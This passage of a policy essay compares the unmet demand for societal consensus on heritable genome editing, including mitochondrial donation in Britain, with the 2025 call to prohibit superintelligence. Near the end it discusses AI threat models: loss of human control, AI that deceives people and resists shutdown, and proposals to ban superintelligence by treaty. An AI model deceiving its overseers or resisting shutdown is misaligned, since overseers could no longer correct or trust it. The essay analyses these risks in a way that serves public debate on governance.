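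Congress passed the rider without the kind of public discussion the summit wanted, and the rider contains no condition that would end it. Because it has to be renewed with the budget, it could also lapse without any member of Congress voting to allow germline editing. NPR (2025) reported that some observers thought American policy might change because the Trump administration dislikes regulation and supports fertility treatment.

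In China, the births seem to have done more to change the law than the summit did. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) describes research on the Chinese government's regulatory reforms after the 2018 scandal. The summit's statement may have contributed, since critics condemned He Jiankui partly by that standard, and their condemnation helped make the births a scandal. But experimenting on babies without a medical license would have caused outrage anyway.

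### A condition without an examiner

No group ever had the job of finding out whether a consensus exists. The committees that met after 2015 wrote medical criteria and governance frameworks instead. Researchers have asked citizens' juries about editing, but the jurors had no power to declare a consensus on anyone else's behalf.

With no one to check their claims, people have described opinion in whatever way suited their argument. In March 2020, Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky warned in *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* that the consensus against heritable changes had "collapsed". Seven months later, Hasson and Darnovsky co-published the survey that found a near consensus against such changes. The first claim is about scientists and bioethicists and the second is about governments, so both can be true, but neither is about the public.

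The claim that there is no consensus has been based on equally little evidence. Bruce Levine, a cancer gene therapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Penn Today's *Scientists seek better guidelines for editing genes in human embryos* that no conversation with society at large had taken place. He is very probably right, but nobody was responsible for holding one.

The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, an international network of scholars, has come closest to keeping that conversation going. After its summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2025, it called for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity, as Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* reported. The organizers argue in *A Reset for Bioethics* that earlier deliberation began with the science and technology, and that it should now cover a wider range of questions. Widening the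 discussion would improve it but also lengthen it, and the proposal includes no way of telling when people have agreed.

Nobody is assigned to judge whether the public has reached consensus. This helps opponents of editing, because no committee can certify a consensus that does not exist. But it also means the condition cannot guide anyone who sincerely wants to meet it. A company that spent ten years consulting the public would have nobody to ask whether it had done enough.

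### Companies and a better editor

The demand for consensus faced little commercial pressure until 2025, when three American start-ups said they were pursuing technology for gene-edited babies. Bootstrap Bio, in California, was looking for its first investors and was interested in enhancing intelligence, according to cybertechmag (2025). The entrepreneur Cathy Tie launched the Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, and told NPR that she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The third was Preventive, described in Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). Its founder, Lucas Harrington, a former student of Jennifer Doudna, has estimated that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000.

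On 27 May 2025, before Tie and Harrington had presented their companies, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that nobody could make such editing safe, that there was no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacked the regulation and "ethical consensus" to go ahead. The three organizations wanted governments to strengthen legal bans. They also wanted institutions to deny academic and financial rewards to researchers who ignored the moratorium, and to restrict their access to equipment and materials.

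BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force. But its backers have more influence than a committee of academics, because the alliance alone represents more than 400 companies, universities and patient groups. Some business interests favored going ahead with heritable editing, but the backers have a commercial motive for restraint. Many of the alliance's members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, and the declaration warns that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the whole field's credibility.

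The organizations have changed their position on when the ban should end. The original call set a period of ten years. ISCT renewed the call in November 2025, but *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) listed robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across generations as the conditions, and did not include public agreement. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, asked for a moratorium until, among other things, "society reaches a consensus on its use". Hunt runs the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. A company has little reason to plan around a condition if the people who support it add and remove it this easily.

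In Gizmodo, the bioethicist Kerry Bowman raised a practical objection to a moratorium. He could see the value of spending ten years on public engagement, but he expected that everyone would shelve the subject instead. He still preferred no germline editing until there was a larger consensus, so he accepted the condition but doubted that a moratorium would help to meet it.

Then the technical obstacle shrank. In June 2026, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues reported work from Egli's laboratory at Columbia in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. They used base editing, in which a modified enzyme nicks one strand of the DNA instead of cutting through both, and a second enzyme changes a single letter. They targeted PCSK9, which affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, two genes for fetal hemoglobin. They chose these genes because scientists had studied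 them well, and did not suggest that any embryo needed the change.

In one experiment the team injected the editor as a protein into fertilized eggs and later examined 77 cells from 13 embryos. Both copies of PCSK9 carried the intended edit in 61 percent of the cells, one copy did in 23 percent, and 16 percent of the cells were unedited. The targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells the team checked from base-edited embryos. With ordinary CRISPR at the same sites, more than a third of the tests failed to detect the targeted DNA, a sign that the cut had destroyed or rearranged it.

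Two problems remained. Seven of the nine embryos whose individual cells the team could compare were mosaics, with different edits in different cells, so a child might have the disease gene in some tissues and not in others. The form of the editor also affected embryo development. Eight of the 25 fertilized eggs that received it as a protein developed to the later stages before implantation, but none of the 19 that received it as RNA did.

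The version *Nature* published in September was more cautious. In it, the team reported that base editing had caused large chromosomal deletions after all, though much less often than CRISPR. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) quotes Egli as saying that it is "currently not possible" to edit embryos safely for patients. He expected the findings to discourage misuse. A company that had relied on the June version would have been using a safety claim that the team revised about three months later.

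Some scientists thought Egli's team had broken an informal understanding. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American, in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the study "kind of opens the floodgates". If there was such an agreement, it was stricter than the 2015 statement, which called for laboratory research to continue. It also did not bind researchers in other countries. Researchers in China had been base editing embryos since 2017, and a team at the University of Cambridge (2026) used the method that same June to study a gene that embryos need to develop.

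The Cambridge work had charitable and public funding. For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so American laboratories depend on private sources. Genomic Prediction, an embryo-testing company, helped fund the Columbia study. Nucleus Genomics, which screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as height and intelligence, will support the next stage, and its chief clinical officer is a co-author. A spokeswoman told Zimmer that the company saw itself as a natural pathway for bringing such technologies into clinics, as part of a "Genetic Optimization" service. Congress meant the funding ban as a moral restraint, but it has given companies more influence over the research.

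Undark (2026) reported that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after what Tie called "co-founder conflict", and that she started another company, Origin Genomics. By late September, Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes the company's aim as proving that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Such proof would address the safety half of the 2015 condition but not the other half.

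### Which restraint is doing the work

No company has announced a pregnancy, most likely because the technique still does not work well enough. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told Gizmodo in 2025 that "the big restriction now is safety". He predicted that once scientists solved the safety problem, ethical objections would mostly fail to stop people from modifying their children.

Law is also a restraint, as Preventive's plans show. The company has looked for places to work outside the United States, including the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Moving makes sense if US law is in its way, but would gain it nothing if it were waiting for society to agree, because that consensus is missing in the Emirates too.

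Professional disapproval has worked unevenly. It ended He Jiankui's university career but did not stop his experiment, and it did not keep the Columbia study out of *Nature*. It works best on people who need a university post, a grant or journal publication, but a start-up with private investors can do without all three.

The call for consensus may have influenced professional opinion, but nobody can now separate its effect from other causes. Scientists who heard for a decade that they must not proceed without societal consensus may have grown more reluctant to do so, and investors and universities may have noticed. The 2025 call for a moratorium drew on the idea. But the same scientists were also reading about shattered chromosomes and a colleague in prison, which could have made them reluctant too. Measuring what the demand added would require a case in which heritable editing was safe,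 legal and profitable but people still held back because the public had not agreed, and no such case has occurred.

This should worry advocates of public consent to superintelligence. The call for consensus on germline editing could look effective during the long period when the technique was visibly failing. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each more capable system before anyone knows whether the final step is safe.

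The most recent proposal relies less on persuasion. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported in October on a JAMA article in which Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson call for enforceable international rules on embryo editing. They think genetic research and commercial interest are moving faster than the basic science and the oversight. They want governments to implement principles that American and British academies have already developed, with credible international oversight. Such rules could reach a company that moves abroad if the country it moves to signs up. But enforcement only puts a decision into effect, and the academies' current criteria require only public dialogue.

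## Mitochondrial donation in Britain: a heritable change that was authorized

In February 2015, ten months before the Washington summit asked for broad societal consensus, the British Parliament voted to let doctors make a heritable genetic change. No country had done so before. Parliament acted without waiting for a consensus because British law already specified who could decide.

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry 37 genes of their own, compared with about 21,000 in the nucleus. A child inherits these genes only from its mother, and faults in them can cause blindness or fatal heart disease. Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe how a team in Newcastle uses pronuclear transfer to keep most of the faulty mitochondria out of an embryo. Embryologists fertilize an egg from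 the patient and one from a healthy donor. Eight to 13 hours later, while the genetic material from egg and sperm is still in two packets called pronuclei, they remove the pronuclei from both eggs and put the patient's pair into the donor's egg. The embryo then has nuclear DNA from the intended parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. A girl born from it will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

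### From prohibition to licence

British law allowed clinics to treat patients only with eggs and embryos whose DNA was unaltered. In 2008, after nearly two years of debate, Parliament kept that rule but allowed later regulations, if both Houses approved them, to permit techniques against serious mitochondrial disease. *Research into Policy* (Craven, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) is the Newcastle team's own account of what followed.

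*Sharpening the cutting edge* (Haimes and Taylor, 2017) reports that the request to use the new power came in 2010 from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, together with the Newcastle scientists who hoped to offer the treatment. The government asked the HFEA for a scientific review, and an expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, which is weaker than finding evidence that it was safe. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics held its own six-month inquiry and supported clinical use in June 2012.

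Ministers had also asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. The resulting dialogue cost £220,000 and had five parts. Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, describes them in detail.

| Part of the dialogue | Participants | Selection | Balance of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London | About 30 in each city | Recruited to reflect a broad range of people | In favor, with conditions |
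| Face-to-face survey | 979 | Representative sample | Mostly in favor |
| Open meetings in London and Manchester | 53 and 39 | Volunteers | Mostly in favor |
| Patient focus group and one interview | 7 | People affected by the disease | Mostly in favor |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 responses | Volunteers | More against than for |

Each workshop met twice, for about five hours at a time. On the first day participants learned the biology from a scientist, a cartoon video and a quiz. On the second they discussed the ethics with a bioethicist and voted three times during the day. They broadly supported the technique but wanted a fuller assessment of its safety first, as well as strict regulation, counseling for parents and free access through the National Health Service.

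The government published draft regulations in February 2014, consulted again, and put the final version to Parliament that December. The Commons approved it by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015. The Society of Biology's *Society supports vote to introduce mitochondrial DNA transfer* (2015) notes that this was a free vote, meaning the parties did not tell their members how to vote. In the Lords, Lord Deben proposed an amendment, reproduced in Alton's *Extracts from the debate on the motion moved by Lord Deben*, to withhold approval until a committee of both Houses had examined safety and legal compliance. The Lords backed the regulations by 280 to 48 on 24 February.

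Even then, no clinic could begin without a licence from the HFEA. The HFEA waited for another expert panel before it approved "cautious clinical use" in 2016, and it gave Newcastle the first clinic licence in 2017. When Progress Educational Trust reported the first British births, it said this was still the only licence. The clinic also needs the HFEA's permission for each patient. A committee must find that the woman's mitochondrial DNA puts her child at significant risk of serious illness or disability.

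### Eight children

In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) that its clinic had received 196 referrals and submitted 36 applications for mitochondrial donation. The HFEA had decided 32 of these and approved them all. HFEA (2025) reports that 35 patients had been approved by 1 July. The clinic applied only for women whom embryo testing was unlikely to help, so the lack of refusals does not show that the HFEA's review was a formality. The clinic offered testing to women likely to have some embryos with few faulty mitochondria, and 18 children were born after it.

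Clinicians had collected eggs from 25 of the women approved for pronuclear transfer and had gone on to fertilize eggs from 22. Eight women became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant.

Some of the mother's mitochondria usually travel with the pronuclei. In five of the newborns, the standard blood test found none of her faulty mitochondrial DNA. In the other three, it made up 5, 12 and 16 percent of the total. All three levels are well below those that usually cause disease, but they may rise. In about a fifth of the stem cell lines that researchers have made from such embryos, the mother's mitochondrial DNA has completely replaced the donor's, and nobody knows why. Hyslop and colleagues therefore call the treatment "risk reduction". The team had suggested in 2016 that clinics should consider combining it with prenatal screening,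 but none of the women chose prenatal diagnosis.

All eight children were developing normally, and the oldest was five. One had an abnormal heart rhythm that responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away by itself. The doctors could not establish whether the technique had caused either problem. As a result of the follow-up, they now arrange a heart examination for every child in the program at three to six months. The licence only requires the clinic to offer follow-up, and families may decline it.

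Australia legalized mitochondrial donation in 2022. The 2026 review *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* names Australia and Britain as the only countries that regulate pronuclear transfer by law. Australia is planning clinical trials, whereas Britain went straight to a licensed treatment service. Christopher Rudge, a health law scholar at the University of Sydney, said in AusSMC's *First babies born in the UK through mitochondrial donation* that the British results would inform the Australian trials' safety protocols and long-term monitoring.

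Parliament's narrow definition of the permitted use applies only under British law, and clinics elsewhere have been less careful. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news report from August 2026, summarized an investigation by *Nature* into clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas that were selling the technique as a fertility treatment to women with no mitochondrial disease. One in Kyiv charged from $7,400. There is very little evidence that the technique helps such women. One study had 25 participants and no comparison group, and six of the women gave birth. Scientists worry that children have been born this way without anyone monitoring their health.

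### How the regulator read the public

In March 2013 the HFEA told the government that it had found general support for the technique, "so long as it is safe enough to offer in a treatment setting" (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council recommendations*). This condition was easy to omit, as when a speaker told the Commons in 2015 that years of work had revealed "broad public, ethical and scientific support" (Parallel Parliament, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Debate*).

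In *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, Cussins and Shanks (2013) of the Center for Genetics and Society, which had campaigned against the change, accused the HFEA of misrepresenting its own data. They pointed to the open questionnaire, by far the largest part of the dialogue. Of the 1,235 people who answered its main question, 502 called the techniques unacceptable and 455 accepted them, 106 of those with reservations. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails were also opposed. Cussins and Shanks concluded that a majority disagreed with the techniques. Their figures show clearly more opponents than supporters, but not quite a majority, since opponents made up 41 percent of the answers to the question and about 46 percent once the letters and emails are included.

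The HFEA had good reason to give the questionnaire less weight, because people chose whether to answer it, and those who think a practice gravely wrong are more likely to respond than those who mildly approve. A representative survey is better evidence of what a population thinks, and the workshops are better evidence of what people think once they understand the subject. If most respondents to the questionnaire had been in favor, campaigners would have been right to make the same objection.

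Their other criticisms are harder to answer. In the survey, general questions about science came before the difficult ones, which can make people more favorable. After one study worried participants in early discussions, the organizers stopped mentioning it in later ones. They thought it only tangentially relevant, but they themselves reported that some people's trust in the technique's safety was "easily disrupted by new information", and support is a poor basis for permission if it depends on what people have not heard.

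*Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013), an independent assessment that the sponsors commissioned, called the workshops highly successful. It agreed that the survey's questions could have been better worded and ordered, and it found that some participants in Cardiff doubted whether anything they said would affect the decision.

Haimes and Taylor, of Newcastle University, criticize the wider debate. They found little discussion of egg donation or adoption, and almost none of the women who would provide the eggs. Supporters stressed how few genes were involved, though these genes had to matter a lot for the treatment to be worthwhile. One member of Parliament spoke of eradicating mitochondrial disease from affected families, but seemed unaware that faults in nuclear DNA can cause it too. Campaigners and newspapers concentrated on dying children. Yet of the eight women who became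 pregnant, five came from families affected by blindness and three from families affected by severe heart disease. Blindness is serious enough to meet the legal test, but the debate had led people to expect different patients.

They also object that Parliament voted before scientists had finished the safety experiments the expert panel recommended. This objection would be decisive if the vote had started treatment, but the vote only allowed the HFEA to license clinics, which it did after further research and another review. The workshop participants' demand for more safety evidence was therefore partly met, though Parliament had to trust the regulator to insist on it.

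In the mitochondrial debate, the HFEA helped to request the change, ran the consultation, interpreted the results and would go on to license the treatment. This overlap is a strong reason to separate the roles, as some later proposals would. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that the Nuffield Council wants an independent body, outside government, to coordinate any public debate on genome editing.

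### Did Britain break an international norm?

The Center for Genetics and Society's *A Call on UK to Reject Modifying Genes of Future Generations* argued that approving mitochondrial donation would violate a widespread international agreement against heritable changes. Britain had never signed Europe's Oviedo Convention, so approval did not break a treaty commitment, but it did depart from what most countries with a law on the subject considered right.

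The British government tried to avoid the charge by defining "genetic modification" to exclude the technique, though it accepted that the technique changed the germline. *Germline Genetic Modification and Identity* recounts that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine rejected this distinction in 2016. The committee was right, since a child with a donor's mitochondrial genes has a different genome from the one it would otherwise have had, and a daughter will pass the difference on to any children she has.

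A better reply is that, eleven years after the vote, Britain has still not legalized the editing of nuclear DNA in embryos meant for pregnancy. David King of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert had predicted that the exception would lead "inexorably" to genetically engineered babies. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques* answers that Britain legislates on reproductive technologies case by case and still forbids reproductive cloning. A legislature that approves one use can evidently refuse the next, although this does not guarantee that it will.

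Britain authorized mitochondrial donation in the ordinary sense, because a body with a recognized right to make the decision did so after a public discussion of whether to allow the technique at all. The decision did not reflect a consensus. About a quarter of the MPs who voted were opposed, some on principle, and Britain held no referendum. Other countries had no say, although children born through the technique may one day live and have families there.

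### What could carry over to AI

The most useful feature of the British process for AI is that the Newcastle team could not treat anyone until Parliament acted, so the treatment remained prohibited during any delay or disagreement. An AI company can usually build a more capable system unless somebody stops it. A legislature could reverse this by banning a defined class of systems and keeping the power to lift the ban. It could then vote on a particular use, as Parliament did, and leave a regulator to examine each application. The number of applications would be manageable. Critics worried that the HFEA might face 150 applications a year, but it has approved about four, and few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI systems.

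Case-by-case approval was safe enough in Britain because so little depended on each case. A mistake could do terrible harm to one family, but the regulator could learn from it and refuse the next application. Doctors could watch eight children for several years before treating many more. If the first superintelligence went wrong, regulators might have no chance to apply the lesson to a second.

The small scale of mitochondrial donation also made it easier to justify deciding by majority. People in Britain who think it is wrong live much as they did before the vote, because they don't have to use it and the few children born from it have no power over them. Opponents of a handover to AI would have to live under the AI's decisions, and those in other countries would have had no representation in the parliament that approved the handover.

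Britain could also wait for better evidence without much permanent loss to its patients and scientists, even though clinics in other countries produced babies first. If a country spent seven years deciding whether to permit superintelligence, a company elsewhere might build it in the meantime.

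## The same demand made of superintelligence, and its effect

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and later began competing with those laboratories through his company xAI. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that critics have since used the letter to mock people who worry about future systems. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to no specific action. Neither the letter nor the statement made the public's agreement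 a condition of going ahead.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), sets a lower bar, requiring the AI to beat all humans only at "most" such tasks. A system would probably meet the press release's definition first, and the company that built it could then claim that it had built nothing forbidden under the note's definition.

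The signers, who agree on little else, include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, the pope's AI adviser, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. The three company heads who signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 are not among the names the institute publicized.

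Fortune (2025) reported that more than 1,000 people signed the statement on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety soon put the number above 50,000. In January 2026, Baroness Foster told the House of Lords that there were more than 100,000 signers, but the statement's site showed only 71,390 that July, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. By either count, many people care about the issue, but signers select themselves, so the total is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

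### What the poll measured

The institute released a poll with the statement, and supporters often cite the result as 64 percent to 5. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

Before the main question, respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would significantly outperform the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, outmaneuver human organizations and design better AI systems. They read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such AI, that many researchers thought it could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics "extreme risks". They then rated arguments on both sides.

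Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the 64 percent. Thirty percent of adults wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible", and another 11 percent or so were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes, so the fair comparison is 64 to 16. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that figure includes all the undecided respondents.

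Opposition by four to one still clearly shows that superintelligence lacks strong public buy-in in the United States. But the published results do not show that Americans want their agreement to be required. The 34 percent asked for safety, and most of them might let builders proceed once scientists were satisfied. When the firm asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents favored international scientific organizations and national regulators.

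Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile. The three most popular approaches to AI development were heavy regulation, regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software, even though drugs must pass trials before sale and software usually doesn't have to. Among people who scored high on a test of what current AI can do, 72 percent opposed superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those who scored low. The test counted the belief that AI can already deceive people and resist shutdown as knowledge, and anyone who believes that has a reason to be worried, so the gap isn't clear evidence that opposition grows as people learn more.

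When the institute released the poll, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," and added that the institute had asked. But the poll surveyed only 2,000 Americans, and the institute was campaigning for one of the answers.

### The wording of 2015 and 2025

The Statement on Superintelligence, like the 2015 summit's position on germline editing, has one condition about safety and one about the public, but its terms differ from the summit's in almost every detail.

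| | Gene editing summit, 2015 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What must wait | Clinical use, including the first pregnancy; laboratory research may continue | Any development of superintelligence |
| Form of the demand | Going ahead would be "irresponsible" | A prohibition |
| Safety condition | Researchers have resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable |
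| Public condition | Broad societal consensus | Strong public buy-in |
| What the public agrees to | One proposed application | Not stated; apparently superintelligence as a whole |
| Who judges whether the conditions hold | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The 2015 summit called for consensus across society, while the signers of 2025 want consensus only from scientists and ask the public for buy-in, which is easier to get. A government could claim strong buy-in with 70 percent support even if the other 30 percent felt that the majority had forced superintelligence on them, but it could not claim consensus with a group that large and that aggrieved. "Buy-in" is also what people usually seek for a plan they have already made, so a successful sales campaign could satisfy the 2025 wording. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the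 public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people) because the public would otherwise be angry and not let OpenAI build it.

The newer demand is stronger in one respect. The summit asked for society to approve edits one at a time, whereas the 2025 signers asked for it to decide on superintelligence as a whole. But a single yes would then cover everything that followed, so people who accepted superintelligence because they hoped for cures could find that they had also agreed to handing control to AI.

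The ban has to cover development because superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone releases it. An edited embryo in a dish threatens nobody outside the laboratory, so embryologists can collect evidence of safety before the first pregnancy. AI researchers would have to agree that a superintelligence "will" be safe before anyone had built one to study. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which labor unions, religious groups and family organizations endorsed in March, repeats both conditions but replaces "will" with "can". That test is weaker because a careful team might be able to build a superintelligence safely even if a hurried competitor did not.

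Even some signers overlook the condition that the public agree. In the press release, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

### Aguirre's argument

Aguirre (2025) had already set out a fuller case in March of that year in *Keep the Future Human*, which argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. A chess program is intelligent but narrow, and a simple chatbot is general but does little by itself, so people can manage both. A system with all three could replace people altogether and design its own successors.

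He thinks nobody could control the result. He asks the reader to imagine running a company whose staff all work a hundred times faster than its chief executive, and compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Writing the fern's wishes into the bylaws would not help, because the fern could not follow what the company was doing. He expects people to lose control even if the AI behaves well, because its advice would keep proving right and they would defer to it more and more until they only clicked to approve.

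The fern example shows that a controller who understands nothing has no control, but it does not settle whether a superintelligence could want people to correct it. Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", though he allows for systems with provable safety properties. Nobody now knows how to control a superintelligence, and that is enough for his case for waiting, even if control is possible.

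He proposes four measures. Developers would report the computation used for every large model, measured in arithmetic operations. Governments would limit each model to 10^27 operations in total and to 10^20 operations per second when running. Companies that built systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. Regulators would license the most capable systems only after developers had shown that the systems were safe and controllable.

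Aguirre lists "the bioengineering of humans" among the areas where people have already set limits for themselves. He accepts that people might one day decide that machines would run the world better and hand over control, but he writes that "humanity as a whole" should make such an irreversible decision, after a global and inclusive discussion. Although he describes in detail how to count arithmetic operations, he gives no procedure by which humanity could decide.

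### A treaty to enforce the ban

The most detailed design for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how the prohibition in the 2025 statement could work in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful states.

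The treaty would forbid training a model with more than 10^24 operations, which is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and less than several existing models used. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in facilities open to inspectors. It would also ban research into better training methods, because each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that needed 10^27 operations when Aguirre proposed his cap would need about 1.5 × 10^26 by December 2026.

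Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly stronger measures to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They admit that it would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

The paper quotes both conditions of the 2025 statement and then drops the one about the public. Its suggested conditions for ending the halt are a long record of success in alignment research, established agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the first superintelligence. World leaders could add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. They could also add public agreement, but Scher and colleagues do not suggest it. Scher and colleagues want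 few parties to have a say in changing the treaty so that it can adapt quickly. Two governments could therefore end the halt for everyone. The germline committees made the same change after 2015, when they kept their safety criteria and dropped the demand for societal consensus.

### The case against a ban

In an exchange with supporters that Mowshowitz recounts, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement sounds agreeable only because it leaves out the enforcement. He argued that any working version would need a global body with nearly unchecked power, and he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". That is a good defense of signing a short statement, but Ball's worry is partly justified, since the treaty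 would put inspectors in data centers and have governments monitor thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

Others doubt that any ban would hold. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable, and Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than nuclear weapons, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda might build it first. He is wrong about al-Qaeda for now, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips. Aguirre points out that one company makes the machines that etch these chips and another manufactures most of them. Markham's argument will get stronger if methods keep improving, because ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want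 to restrict research as well as chips, but restrictions on research are much harder to verify.

Markham attacked a one-sided moratorium, which almost nobody in the debate had proposed, but he was right that it would be weak. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else overtook them.

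A ban would also delay benefits. Lord Patel wanted fast progress on proteins, disease and energy, and two thirds of respondents in the institute's poll thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Aguirre replies that controllable tools can deliver most of this, and that if people wait, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is plausible for a delay of five years, but over several decades a great many people now alive would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. Demanding public agreement therefore means giving up far more here than it does for germline editing, and its advocates have to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay.

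### What governments did with the demand

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened that debate, on 29 January 2026, by asking what plans the British government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. His main precedent came from embryo research (Hansard, 2026). Mary Warnock's committee proposed the 14-day limit on growing human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days, and he wanted Britain to act equally early on AI. Warnock's limit is a good example of settling a moral question in advance, but Parliament enacted the committee's proposal without waiting for the public to agree.

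Of the ten peers who spoke before the minister, only Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones mentioned public agreement, and both were describing statements by campaigners. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that existing regulators would oversee most AI systems where people use them, and that the government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She concluded that Britain would be safest as a leader in developing and deploying AI. She did not mention a moratorium, and she called public trust "vital to AI adoption". Three days earlier, according to Hansard, she had told the House that people still disputed what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her reply as a dismissal.

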